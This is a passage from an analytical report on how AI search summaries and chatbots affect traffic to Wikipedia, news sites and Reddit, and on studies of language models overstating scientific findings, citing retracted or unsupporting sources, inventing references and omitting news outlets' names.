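These percentages apply only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches, the April figures imply that outside clicks fell by about 15%. That would still be a serious loss for a site that gets most of its visitors from Google.

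The Wikipedia estimate looks much smaller, but this could be because overviews appear on only some searches. If American search visits to Wikipedia fell by 13% and each overview cut clicks by 40%, overviews would have had to appear on about a third of the American searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia. That is plausible for an encyclopedia, because factual questions suit a short summary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that Wikipedia may lose less than other publishers and that Agarwal and Sen's volunteers were unusually active users.

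Nearly all the drop in clicks came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appeared. Participants made 0.32 clicks per search with these overviews and 0.60 without them. Overviews lower down made no difference. Google probably places them lower for different kinds of questions, though, so moving every overview down the page might not restore the lost clicks.

When the overview was at the top, the first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12. Wikipedia often ranks near the top of Google's results, so it could lose more clicks than sites further down.

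The experiment did not cover phones, and it lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show how habits develop. It also counted clicks to all outside websites together, so there is no separate figure for newspapers or Wikipedia.

### Google's reply on useful visits

Google says AI Overviews help both users and publishers. In August 2025 Elizabeth Reid, who runs its search business, argued that AI was leading to more searches and "higher quality clicks". On this view, people who click after reading a summary already know they want more, so they are worth more to a publisher than visitors who glance at a page and leave.

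Agarwal and Sen tested both parts of the claim. Participants with AI Overviews made no more searches than those without them. When they clicked, they left just as quickly and spent about the same time on the site. If the summaries had mostly removed brief, unsatisfying visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. By these measures, the lost visits therefore seem to have been about as valuable as those that remained. An effect on the number of searches might take longer than two weeks to appear.

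People who had seen AI Overviews also did not rate Google easier to use or its results better. Agarwal and Sen conclude that publishers lost traffic without any measurable benefit to users. Their conclusion may understate the benefit, because a summary could save people a few seconds on each search without changing how they rate Google two weeks later.

Google also points to the links inside the summaries, but few people use them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which examined a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States, reports that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. They were also more likely to end their browsing session when an overview appeared. The researchers accounted for differences between people and between types of search, but unlike Agarwal and Sen, they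 did not control who saw the summaries.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. This is consistent with the 1% figure, which is a share of visits to the summaries. By either measure, a publisher cited in a summary gains very few visitors from the citation.

British regulators have proposed letting publishers withdraw from AI Overviews, but a newspaper that withdraws will still lose visits if Google writes the summary from other sources. Agarwal and Sen add that payment for each citation would not replace the subscribers, reader data and brand familiarity that come from visits.

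### What the figures say about news sites

News publishers have reported larger losses than Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite an August 2025 report by Jessica Davies that linked AI Overviews to a 25% drop in referral traffic to publishers. Referral traffic can also fall because Google changes its rankings, a major story ends or readers move to other platforms. The 25% figure is therefore weaker evidence of the effect of AI Overviews than Agarwal and Sen's experiment, although it concerns publishers more directly.

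The Reuters Institute notes that for breaking news, Google often shows a row of publishers' articles instead of an AI Overview. Google is more likely to summarise the background to a story, such as the history of a conflict. A newspaper that depends on search visitors to its explainers and advice columns may therefore lose more traffic than one whose visitors come for the latest news.

Chatbots can also reduce visits when people use them instead of a search engine. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which people who took up chatbots made about 20% fewer searches, and most of the lost browsing was on smaller websites. In another study they cite, people who took up chatbots visited a wider range of sites. Both findings could be true if people make fewer routine visits but sometimes follow a chatbot's suggestion to an unfamiliar site.

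The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that only 4% of people surveyed in 27 countries and territories always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. These are percentages of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news, so the 4% figure makes chatbots look worse for publishers than it should. Only 9% used chatbots for news, which means a little over four in ten of those users always or often clicked through. Because the 4% and 9% are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%.

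The 4% figure is therefore low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. It is a fair guide to how many readers chatbots currently send to publishers overall, but a poor guide to how a typical user behaves. The figure is 1% in Britain and 8% in South Korea, where use is above average.

These figures are self-reported, and people's reasons for clicking are perhaps more informative. The main reason people visit news sites from any of these services is to get more detail. This was a reason for 51% of people who clicked through from chatbots, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media, so chatbots seem to satisfy somewhat more of the demand for detail.

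### Why Reddit gained comments

AI summaries do not reduce activity on every site. Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities on particular subjects. Google's rules keep sexually explicit material out of AI Overviews, so they compared Reddit's ordinary communities with its adult ones, which still appear in normal search results. They followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and treated the international expansion of AI Overviews on 15 August 2024 as the start of the effect.

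Daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to those in adult communities, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Small and medium-sized communities gained the most in relative terms. The researchers found no clear change in the number of new posts.

Zhang and colleagues explain the increase by arguing that a summary can fully answer a factual question, such as what the capital of France is, but cannot fully replace a discussion of what living in Paris is like, and so may lead people to that discussion. They had a language model classify the communities, and comments increased 2.3 times as much in those built around experience as in those built around facts. By this reasoning, AI summaries should reduce visits to encyclopedias while increasing visits to discussion sites.

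Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that AI Overviews cite Reddit very often, following a data-sharing agreement between Reddit and Google, although Reddit doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results. The summaries may therefore have made Reddit more visible while pushing Wikipedia further down the page.

The comparison with adult communities has weaknesses. Anything that reduced activity only in those communities, such as new age checks, would look like a gain for the rest of Reddit. American users also already had AI Overviews from May 2024, so the "before" period included some of the effect. The difference between factual and experience-based communities is more persuasive, because a general decline in adult communities would not easily explain it.

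The benefit may also be temporary. After Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page, experience-based communities lost their advantage in comments, and their advantage in commenters shrank by 59%. Apparently, people could get more of what they wanted by asking Google follow-up questions.

Reddit provides some of the only evidence on how search summaries affect participation as well as visits. This evidence suggests that an answer engine can bring contributors to a site when its answers leave people with something to discuss. But commenting is much easier than editing an encyclopedia, so even a summary that sent more readers to Wikipedia might not produce many new editors.

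### Wikipedia's own test of AI summaries

The Wikimedia Foundation had considered adding AI summaries to Wikipedia itself, in simpler language than the articles. Its project page on MediaWiki, *Simple Article Summaries*, describes a December 2024 test among people who had installed a browser extension. They opened a summary on 8.09% of the pages that offered one. Of the 101 responses to a question about whether the summary was useful, about three-quarters were positive.

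In an earlier study, the eight participants trusted the machine-generated summary highly. Both groups were too small or too self-selected to represent Wikipedia's readers.

On 2 June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-generated summaries on Wikipedia's mobile site, for a small share of readers who chose to take part. It paused the trial a day later, after dozens of volunteer editors objected. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who wrote that the summaries would do "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". The same editor thought Wikipedia had benefited from being sober and boring.

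Another editor objected that volunteers would have had no ordinary way to edit the AI summaries. Human editors make mistakes and have biases, but other people can correct them, and the errors tend to even out over time. An AI summary would have put the work of a single unreliable contributor at the top of an article. The test version carried an "unverified" label, which might have warned readers, but the unchecked text would still have appeared above an article that volunteers had checked.

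The editors had good reason to worry about blame, because a mistake in a summary on Wikipedia's own page would clearly be Wikipedia's, whereas readers can blame Google when it misstates something from Wikipedia. The high trust found in the eight-person study might even have added to the risk, since readers who trust a summary are less likely to check it against the article.

However, neither the small tests nor the editors' objections show how the summaries would have affected Wikipedia's reputation. The cancelled trial would not have measured that either, but the Foundation had planned to check whether the summaries reduced the time people spent on the site or the number of pages they read. That would have been useful evidence on whether people read a summary instead of the article even when the full text is directly below it.

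### Requests for credit and payment

In November 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies to credit the people whose work they use and to use its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, instead of scraping Wikipedia. *Wikipedia tells AI companies to stop scraping and start paying* (Çıtak, 2025) links the request to falling human traffic and a large increase in automated scraping.

The Foundation argues for attribution partly on grounds of trust. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* quotes it as saying that platforms should make clear where information comes from and give people more opportunities to visit and take part in those sources.

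The Wikimedia Attribution Framework recommends how search results and AI assistants should credit Wikimedia content, though companies can ignore it. The essential parts are the name of the source, the title of the article and a link. It also recommends signs of reliability, such as the number of references and the date of the last update, and invitations to contribute or donate.

Better credit would probably do more for Wikipedia's recognition than for its traffic. Someone who sees Wikipedia's name in an answer learns where the facts came from without clicking, and the experiments give little reason to expect many more visits. Payment through Enterprise could replace some lost donations, but money alone doesn't bring in volunteers. The invitations are the only part of the framework aimed directly at recruiting volunteers. They would put a version of the edit button and the donation banner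 inside the answer, which would reach people who never visit Wikipedia if AI companies agreed to display them.

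## Scientific papers and library records: overstated findings and invented references

Scientific journals depend less than news sites on visitors from search engines, because libraries and authors supply much of their income. Answer engines are more likely to harm them by changing what people think a study found. An engine can apply a trial's result to people the trial didn't study, or cite a paper for a claim it doesn't support. It can also rely on a paper that the journal has withdrawn, or cite one that doesn't exist.

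### How a trial result becomes a general claim

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models make findings sound broader than the original papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as Nature and half from medical journals such as The Lancet. The other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles. They gave each model the text, so the results exclude any errors that an answer engine makes while searching.

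They classed a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of these features:

- **A generic statement:** it describes a whole category without saying how many members it applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **The present tense:** it presents a result as true now, instead of reporting what happened in the study.
- **A recommendation:** it tells people what to do, instead of describing what the researchers found.

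A summary overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not.

One of the summaries concerned a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks. Participants took it with or without other diabetes drugs, and it had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model reduced this to the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease.

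Changing "was better" to "is effective" turns the result of one trial into a statement about young patients in general. The summary also leaves out the placebo, so a reader can't tell that the trial did not compare dulaglutide with a rival drug. It omits the 26-week limit too, although a teenager with diabetes may need treatment for decades. The original conclusion also did not call the drug safe. The summary may still be true, but the original conclusion doesn't establish it.

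Other changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted were much smaller. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity, where the paper had "was associated". The researchers compared summaries only with the original text and did not judge whether wider evidence justified a broader claim. Their figures therefore measure how often models departed from a paper's wording, which happened more often than models misled anyone about medicine.

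### How often models overgeneralised

The table gives the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that had a broad conclusion. Such conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts themselves. The last column gives the results when the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
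| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 | 51% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

The most widely quoted result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the models' rates minus the abstracts' 20% rate, and they cover all the study's prompts. The lowest figure, 26%, is for DeepSeek when given a simple request. When the researchers asked for accuracy, the range for the three models was 60% to 73%.

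Asking for accuracy made most models worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested. It broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of only two, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The share of broad conclusions also rose with each version of Claude.

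The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new studies for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The common description of this result as "nearly five times more likely" overstates the gap, because odds grow much faster than percentages when an outcome is common. For example, the odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high in LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts as in the originals, although the shares with such a conclusion were 89% and 20%.

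The experts also set a high standard for comparison. Many people learn about research from press releases or news stories based on them, and university press offices have more reason than the experts to exaggerate. A model that overgeneralises more than a specialist might still do no worse than a press release.

### Whether newer models are more careful

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) examined how people and models judge the wording of scientific claims in *Generics in science communication*. They showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding appeared as a general statement, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might".

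On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the general statements about one point more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek about 0.7 points more. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.2 points less credible than laypeople did. The researchers also asked which wording would best report a typical positive result. ChatGPT-5 chose the flat claim that a treatment "is" effective in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of people's responses. Most people preferred "this study suggests", which was also DeepSeek's most common choice.

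These results suggest that ChatGPT-5 still tended to overgeneralise, but a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor predictor of how it summarises papers. In the questionnaire, DeepSeek chose the cautious wording about as often as people did, yet an earlier version had drawn broad conclusions in nearly half of its summaries, even with a simple request. Researchers would have to repeat the 2025 count with current models to find out whether the problem has shrunk.

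General tests of summary quality don't fill this gap. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found people preferred model-written summaries to human ones. But readers may like a summary because it sounds confident and simple, and leaving out the conditions under which a finding holds helps it sound that way. The paper also warns that language models used as judges can favour their own writing.

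Even a faithful summary can overstate a study if the engine reads only part of it. Many papers are behind paywalls, but their abstracts are free. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, where authors usually explain their doubts.

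*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* found a similar problem with cancer trials. Models could usually tell from a trial's title and abstract whether the treatment had worked, but some trials misled them when they were given only the authors' conclusions. In two of the ten cases that misled OpenAI's o1, the conclusions clearly stated which group did better, but the model mistook the comparison group for the treated one. The authors' wording may have caused many of the other errors. Answer engines therefore repeat some of scientists' exaggeration and add to it.

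### Medical answers and the sources they cite

A reader could correct an overstated summary by opening the cited source, if the source contains the claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system built to test whether cited sources support the claims attached to them. The system put 800 common medical questions to seven models, split the answers into separate statements and compared each statement with the sources the model had cited. Doctors' independent assessments supported its findings.

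Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of answers did, and about 30% of individual statements lacked support. If the unsupported statements had been spread evenly, far more than half of the answers would have contained at least one, since even an answer with only five statements would have had an 83% chance of including one. They must therefore have been concentrated in some of the answers, and a reader can't easily tell which ones.

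A statement can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. A model may correctly give the usual dose of a painkiller but link to a page about its side effects. The patient gets good information but can't confirm it from the link, and the organisation behind the page gets credit for advice it never gave. Sources that contradict the statement are more dangerous, and the published range of 50% to 90% combines both kinds.

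More recent models still cite pages that don't support their claims, at least on general research questions. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 94% of the links from leading models worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

### Answers that use retracted papers

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, distinguishes three tests for a source: whether it exists, supports the claim and is adequate for the reader's purpose. A retracted paper can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Journals retract papers for fraud, serious errors, plagiarism or ethical breaches, but copies and earlier discussions of the findings remain online, where a model can learn from them.

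In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 well-known papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. They submitted each title and abstract 30 times. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

They then took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It agreed or responded positively about two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been correct, because a retraction removes one piece of evidence without proving the claim false. A good answer would still have mentioned the retraction.

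The first test did not show whether the model lacked a record of the retractions or had one and did not use it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models directly about 161 of the retracted papers. The models wrongly classed 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Their answers often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title and abstract, which suggests that the models were only checking the text they were given. For papers in good standing, only about one answer in a thousand wrongly reported a retraction.

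None of these models could search the web, where retraction notices are easy to find. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools, most of which could search the web, between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked every tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any paper.

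This scoring is strict, because one wrong answer out of five counts as a failure and a vague warning such as "controversial" counts as wrong. The first two questions matter most to ordinary users, because few people think to ask whether a paper has been retracted. The tools differed less on these two questions. Copilot included retracted papers without warning in its overviews or article lists for two of the 15 topics; ChatGPT 5 did so for three; Claude, Perplexity, ScienceOS and Consensus for six each; and SciSpace for eight.

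A tool can also avoid citing retracted papers without detecting the retractions, by inventing references instead. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers, according to the main results table, and gave a warning in 32. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

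These counts show that chatbots with access to a retraction notice may mention it in one answer and leave it out of the next. They don't measure how often retracted papers turn up in everyday answers, because the researchers wrote questions that pointed to such papers.

Some chatbot warnings about retracted papers are too vague to help. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment with chatbots. In April they classified papers as retracted or not, but by July they had begun to call some "worth double-checking". Metze, one of the researchers, considers this warning useless in practice. It could help a reader who then looks up the paper, but a reader willing to look up every reference would not need it.

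### Invented references reach the archives

DeepSeek's invented papers often looked convincing. At first it mostly supplied a title, but later it added authors, a journal and a year. Yao and colleagues also asked DeepSeek about 20 papers in good standing, and it invented references for all of them. ChatGPT-4o did so in only five of its 93 answers about retracted papers and Grok 3 in 15, so the frequency varied greatly between systems in use at the same time. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found rates from 11% to 57% across commercial models.

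Librarians and archivists have to deal with users who try to find these works. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has large historical archives, warned in a notice that chatbots were producing false references to its records. Library Learning Space (2026) dates the notice to December 2025. ICRC's *Important notice* says the false references can include made-up catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. It advises people to use the ICRC's online catalogue or published scholarly works instead.

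The notice also claims, too strongly, that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. In the Tow Center's test of news excerpts, Copilot declined more queries than it answered. Still, a chatbot that usually answers will often do so when it should not.

Archives find it harder than libraries to show that a document does not exist. A published article should appear on its journal's website and in several databases, so its absence from all of them is strong evidence that it was invented. A letter or a prison register may exist in a single copy, in a box that nobody has fully catalogued. The reference may also be a garbled version of a real one, or the document may be in another institution. An archivist may need to rule out these possibilities before telling a user that the chatbot made up the reference.

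Scientific American reports that Sarah Falls, who runs researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, finds it "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of those questions contain invented citations, but others can ask for real documents, so the share with invented citations must be below 15%. The 15% is also only an estimate, and staff may not recognise every question written with ChatGPT's help.

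Yao and colleagues' experiment documents individual invented references, and the Library of Virginia has received some from its users. heise online's *AI* calls the ICRC the latest in a growing list of institutions to complain publicly. There is much less evidence of how much staff time is spent searching for these references or whether the problem is growing. A system that invents fewer references may still create more work for librarians if many more people use it.

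There is even less evidence that users suspect archives of hiding things. The ICRC says that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". It probably wrote this because someone had made the accusation or staff expected it, but the notice describes no actual case. A user could easily become suspicious, since the ICRC is known for confidential work in wars and prisons, and a chatbot may have supplied a precise catalogue number. A user who believed the chatbot would see the archivist's denial as concealment, and would trust the archive less and the engine more because of the engine's mistake.

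### Trust in scientists and trust in chatbots

Most people still seem to trust a scientist more than a chatbot. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues in the Journal of Science Communication, reports two experiments. Participants in Germany imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read accurate information about the particles and their possible risks.

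In the first experiment, in October 2023, 508 people read a conversation with an invented chatbot called ChatAI. Half first saw a warning that its data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning made no clear difference to how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half of the 508 failed a later check of what they remembered reading about the data sources, but excluding them did not change the result. People's existing attitudes to chatbots mattered much more than the warning.

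The second experiment, in February 2024, gave 1,059 people the same information from either ChatAI or a scientist. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 on average and the chatbot's at 5.11, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They rated the credibility of the information at 5.38 when it came from the scientist and 4.96 when it came from the chatbot, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Both of the chatbot's averages were well above the middle of the scale.

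Greussing and colleagues expected participants to trust the chatbot more, on the theory that people see machines as more objective than humans. Instead, participants rated the scientist as more objective, and the researchers conclude that this is why they also trusted the scientist more. That may be right, but participants gave both ratings at the same time, and the ratings were so closely related that participants may hardly have distinguished between objectivity and trust. Someone who liked the scientist for any reason could have given high ratings for both.

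The experiments took place when chatbots were much less familiar, and participants read a ready-made conversation about a subject few of them cared about. The experiments also compared a scientist with a chatbot as if they were rivals, although answer engines get much of their information from scientists. Neither measured whether using a chatbot changed people's trust in scientists, so a high rating for the professor doesn't rule out that poor summaries damage that trust.

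Apparent contradictions could cause such damage. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a study in which drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 turned this into a general statement that coffee does not significantly increase these heartbeats. If a later study found an increase among heavy drinkers or people with heart disease, both findings could be correct for the people studied, but someone who had read only the general statement would think that scientists had changed their minds.

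Peters and colleagues similarly argue that inflated claims can undermine trust when expectations go unmet. This is plausible, but an overstated finding could also make science seem more useful and raise trust for years before anyone is disappointed. Retractions could have a similar delayed effect. A reader who learns that an answer relied on a withdrawn paper may think less of the journal, even though the journal had already retracted the paper and the engine's answer left the retraction out.

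### Who gains from a plain summary

Comparisons with experts leave out the many people who would otherwise read no research at all. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, consider this the strongest objection to their own criticism of AI summaries. A parent whose child has been prescribed dulaglutide is unlikely to read the trial, which may be behind a paywall. The parent can still learn what the drug is for from LLaMA's overstated sentence, and get ideas for questions to ask the doctor.

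Spitale and Germani express the trade-off as a formula, V = R × U ÷ C, where V is the value of a summary, R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct from it, U is whether the reader can safely act on it, and C is the attention it takes to read. Shortening a long text at first reduces C faster than R, so V rises. Below a certain length, the summary loses the conditions that make its claims valid, and both U and V collapse.

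The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and Spitale and Germani have not fitted it to data. Its most useful implication is that the safe length depends on the reader's purpose. The sentence about dulaglutide may be enough for someone deciding whether to read the paper, but a doctor choosing a dose needs much more. Spitale and Germani worry that people will save a summary made for the first purpose and later use it for the second, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked whether this happens.

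They also argue that links make shorter summaries safer, because readers can find the missing conditions in the source. Links do help readers who open them, but experiments and browsing data suggest that few do. A link also doesn't help the parent if the paper is paywalled.

Models can summarise some material very well. Spitale and Germani cite a study in which ten physicians judged the best models' summaries of clinical texts as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. But the physicians could fill in missing background, which most people cannot do with a research paper. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very brief model-written summaries of papers could be less readable than the original abstracts.

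A plain-language summary can keep a study's limits. The dulaglutide result could read: "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes controlled their blood sugar better on dulaglutide than on a dummy drug." A parent can understand that sentence, and it doesn't extend the result to safety or long-term use. This wording probably wouldn't make readers trust the researchers less, since participants in Peters and colleagues' study found past-tense findings slightly more credible than general ones.

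## Which outlets and reference works the engines cite

*Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found that in January 2026 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews on news used the BBC as a source, while none of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions did. An engine can therefore affect which institutions gain recognition, and perhaps trust, even when its answers are accurate.

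### How much the sources differ between engines

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google to several systems, including ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with web search switched on. They listed the 100 websites each system cited most and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one.

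The index was 25% for GPT and ordinary Google search, and 24% for GPT and AI Overviews. A score of 25% means that the two lists of 100 sites shared about 40, because 40 is a quarter of the 160 different sites on the two lists combined. AI Overviews and ordinary Google search scored 68%, which means they shared about 81 sites.

GPT drew 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for both Google systems. It also cited news outlets more often. Social media and forums made up almost none of GPT's citations, but 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 13.4% of Google's ordinary results. Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system and appeared in 49% of GPT's answers, although a typical answer had only three citations.

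These questions date from around 2018, and most are factual, which suits an encyclopedia. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 newer questions about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was again the most cited site, but it received only 3.6% of citations.

### Being cited and shaping the answer

A site can appear in an answer's list of sources without contributing much to the text. To measure how much cited sites contributed, Huang and colleagues used a language model to split answers into single factual statements, about 16 per answer. They downloaded the cited pages and cut them into blocks of about 100 words. A second model estimated the probability that each block supported each statement.

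For each page, the researchers kept the highest probability for each statement and averaged them to get the page's coverage score. They then compared each page's score with the average for all pages cited in the same answer. If an answer cites three pages that score 60%, 50% and 25%, the average is 45%, and the third page is 20 points below it.

In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 points below average, while Wikipedia pages scored 5 points above. In GPT's answers, Wikipedia pages scored about 3 points above average. An AI Overview that links to Reddit can therefore seem to draw on ordinary people's experience when its text mostly matches other pages.

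The score shows whether a page supports the text, but the system may not have used that page. A statement that a model produced from its training could still match Wikipedia. Keeping only the highest probability among a page's blocks also favours long pages, because they have more blocks that might match. When the researchers averaged across blocks instead, the shortfall for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 22 points to 1. If many of the forum pages were short, part of their shortfall may have the same cause.

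### A few outlets get many of the news citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from a website where people compare answers from two AI search models at a time. The citations came from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models between March and May 2025, and only 9% led to news outlets.

The OpenAI models gave 67% of their news citations to their 20 most cited outlets, including 23% to the news agency Reuters. The top 20 share was 32% for Google's models and 29% for Perplexity's. Models from the same company cited similar outlets, but the companies differed widely. Reuters received 1.5% of Perplexity's news citations and was not in Google's top 20. The BBC was Perplexity's most cited outlet, with 3.2%, but received 0.8% from OpenAI's models.

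Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one of them. Users tended to choose longer answers. The quality and political leaning of the cited outlets made no clear difference to their choice, and Yang suggests that people may not look closely at which sources an answer cites.

That would fit the experiments in which few people inspected citations. But depending on the company, 90% to 96% of the news citations with a quality rating went to high-quality outlets, so these users rarely had to choose between an answer based on good journalism and one based on bad journalism. The data are therefore a weak test of whether they care about source quality.

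### Credibility compared with ordinary search

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 11,372 queries in up to 243 countries and compared the sources in Google's AI Overviews with those in its ordinary results for the same queries. The overviews cited more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones. They also linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to obscure ones. These differences are statistically significant, but the sample of 2.8 million results is large enough to make even small differences significant.

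Both studies can be right because Yang measured what share of the news outlets cited by models were reputable, while Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with ordinary search. For example, if 92% of rated sources were reputable in AI answers and 95% in ordinary results, the share in AI answers would be high but still lower than in ordinary results.

Aral and colleagues counted medium-credibility sites as low-credibility, which makes the low group larger. They included every kind of website, but only about a fifth of the domains had a credibility rating, so their result leaves out most of the sites the engines cited. Yang studied Google's models in a chat setting, where they may choose sources differently than in AI Overviews.

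Yang found that left-leaning outlets received 15% to 26% of news citations and right-leaning ones at most 1.2%. Aral and colleagues found fewer left-leaning sources and more right-leaning and centrist ones in AI Overviews than in ordinary search results. These findings are compatible, because AI answers can lean left overall but less so than ordinary search. An earlier study of more than 80,000 queries, which Yang cites, also found that an AI search tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News, but that it cited more low-quality material.

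### Canadian reporting and its missing names

Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested whether AI answer engines credit the newsroom that did the reporting, which is hard to tell from averages across outlets. For *AI News Audit*, a McGill University study, they took 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in February 2026 and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about each article's topic without mentioning the outlet.

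The chatbots linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28%. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of its answers but named a Canadian source in only 2%, while ChatGPT linked to one in 29% and named one in 54%. The chatbots named the outlet that published the chosen article in 1% to 16% of answers, depending on the chatbot.

Failing to name the original outlet can be fair, because several newsrooms may have covered the same event independently. Crediting one outlet's reporting to another is harder to defend. In a small check of the public version of Claude, Bridgman and Owen found that it repeated facts from the Toronto Star's report on a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall but credited them to Toronto Life, which had a free article on the subject.

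The answer included the Star's reporting but didn't credit the paper, possibly because the Star has a paywall. Across the study, the chatbots covered some of an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of answers about paywalled articles and 70% of those about free ones.

When Bridgman and Owen named the outlet in the question and asked for sources, the chatbots named it in 74% to 97% of answers. The researchers conclude that leaving out outlets' names is a design choice. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because a chatbot can easily repeat a name the user has just typed.

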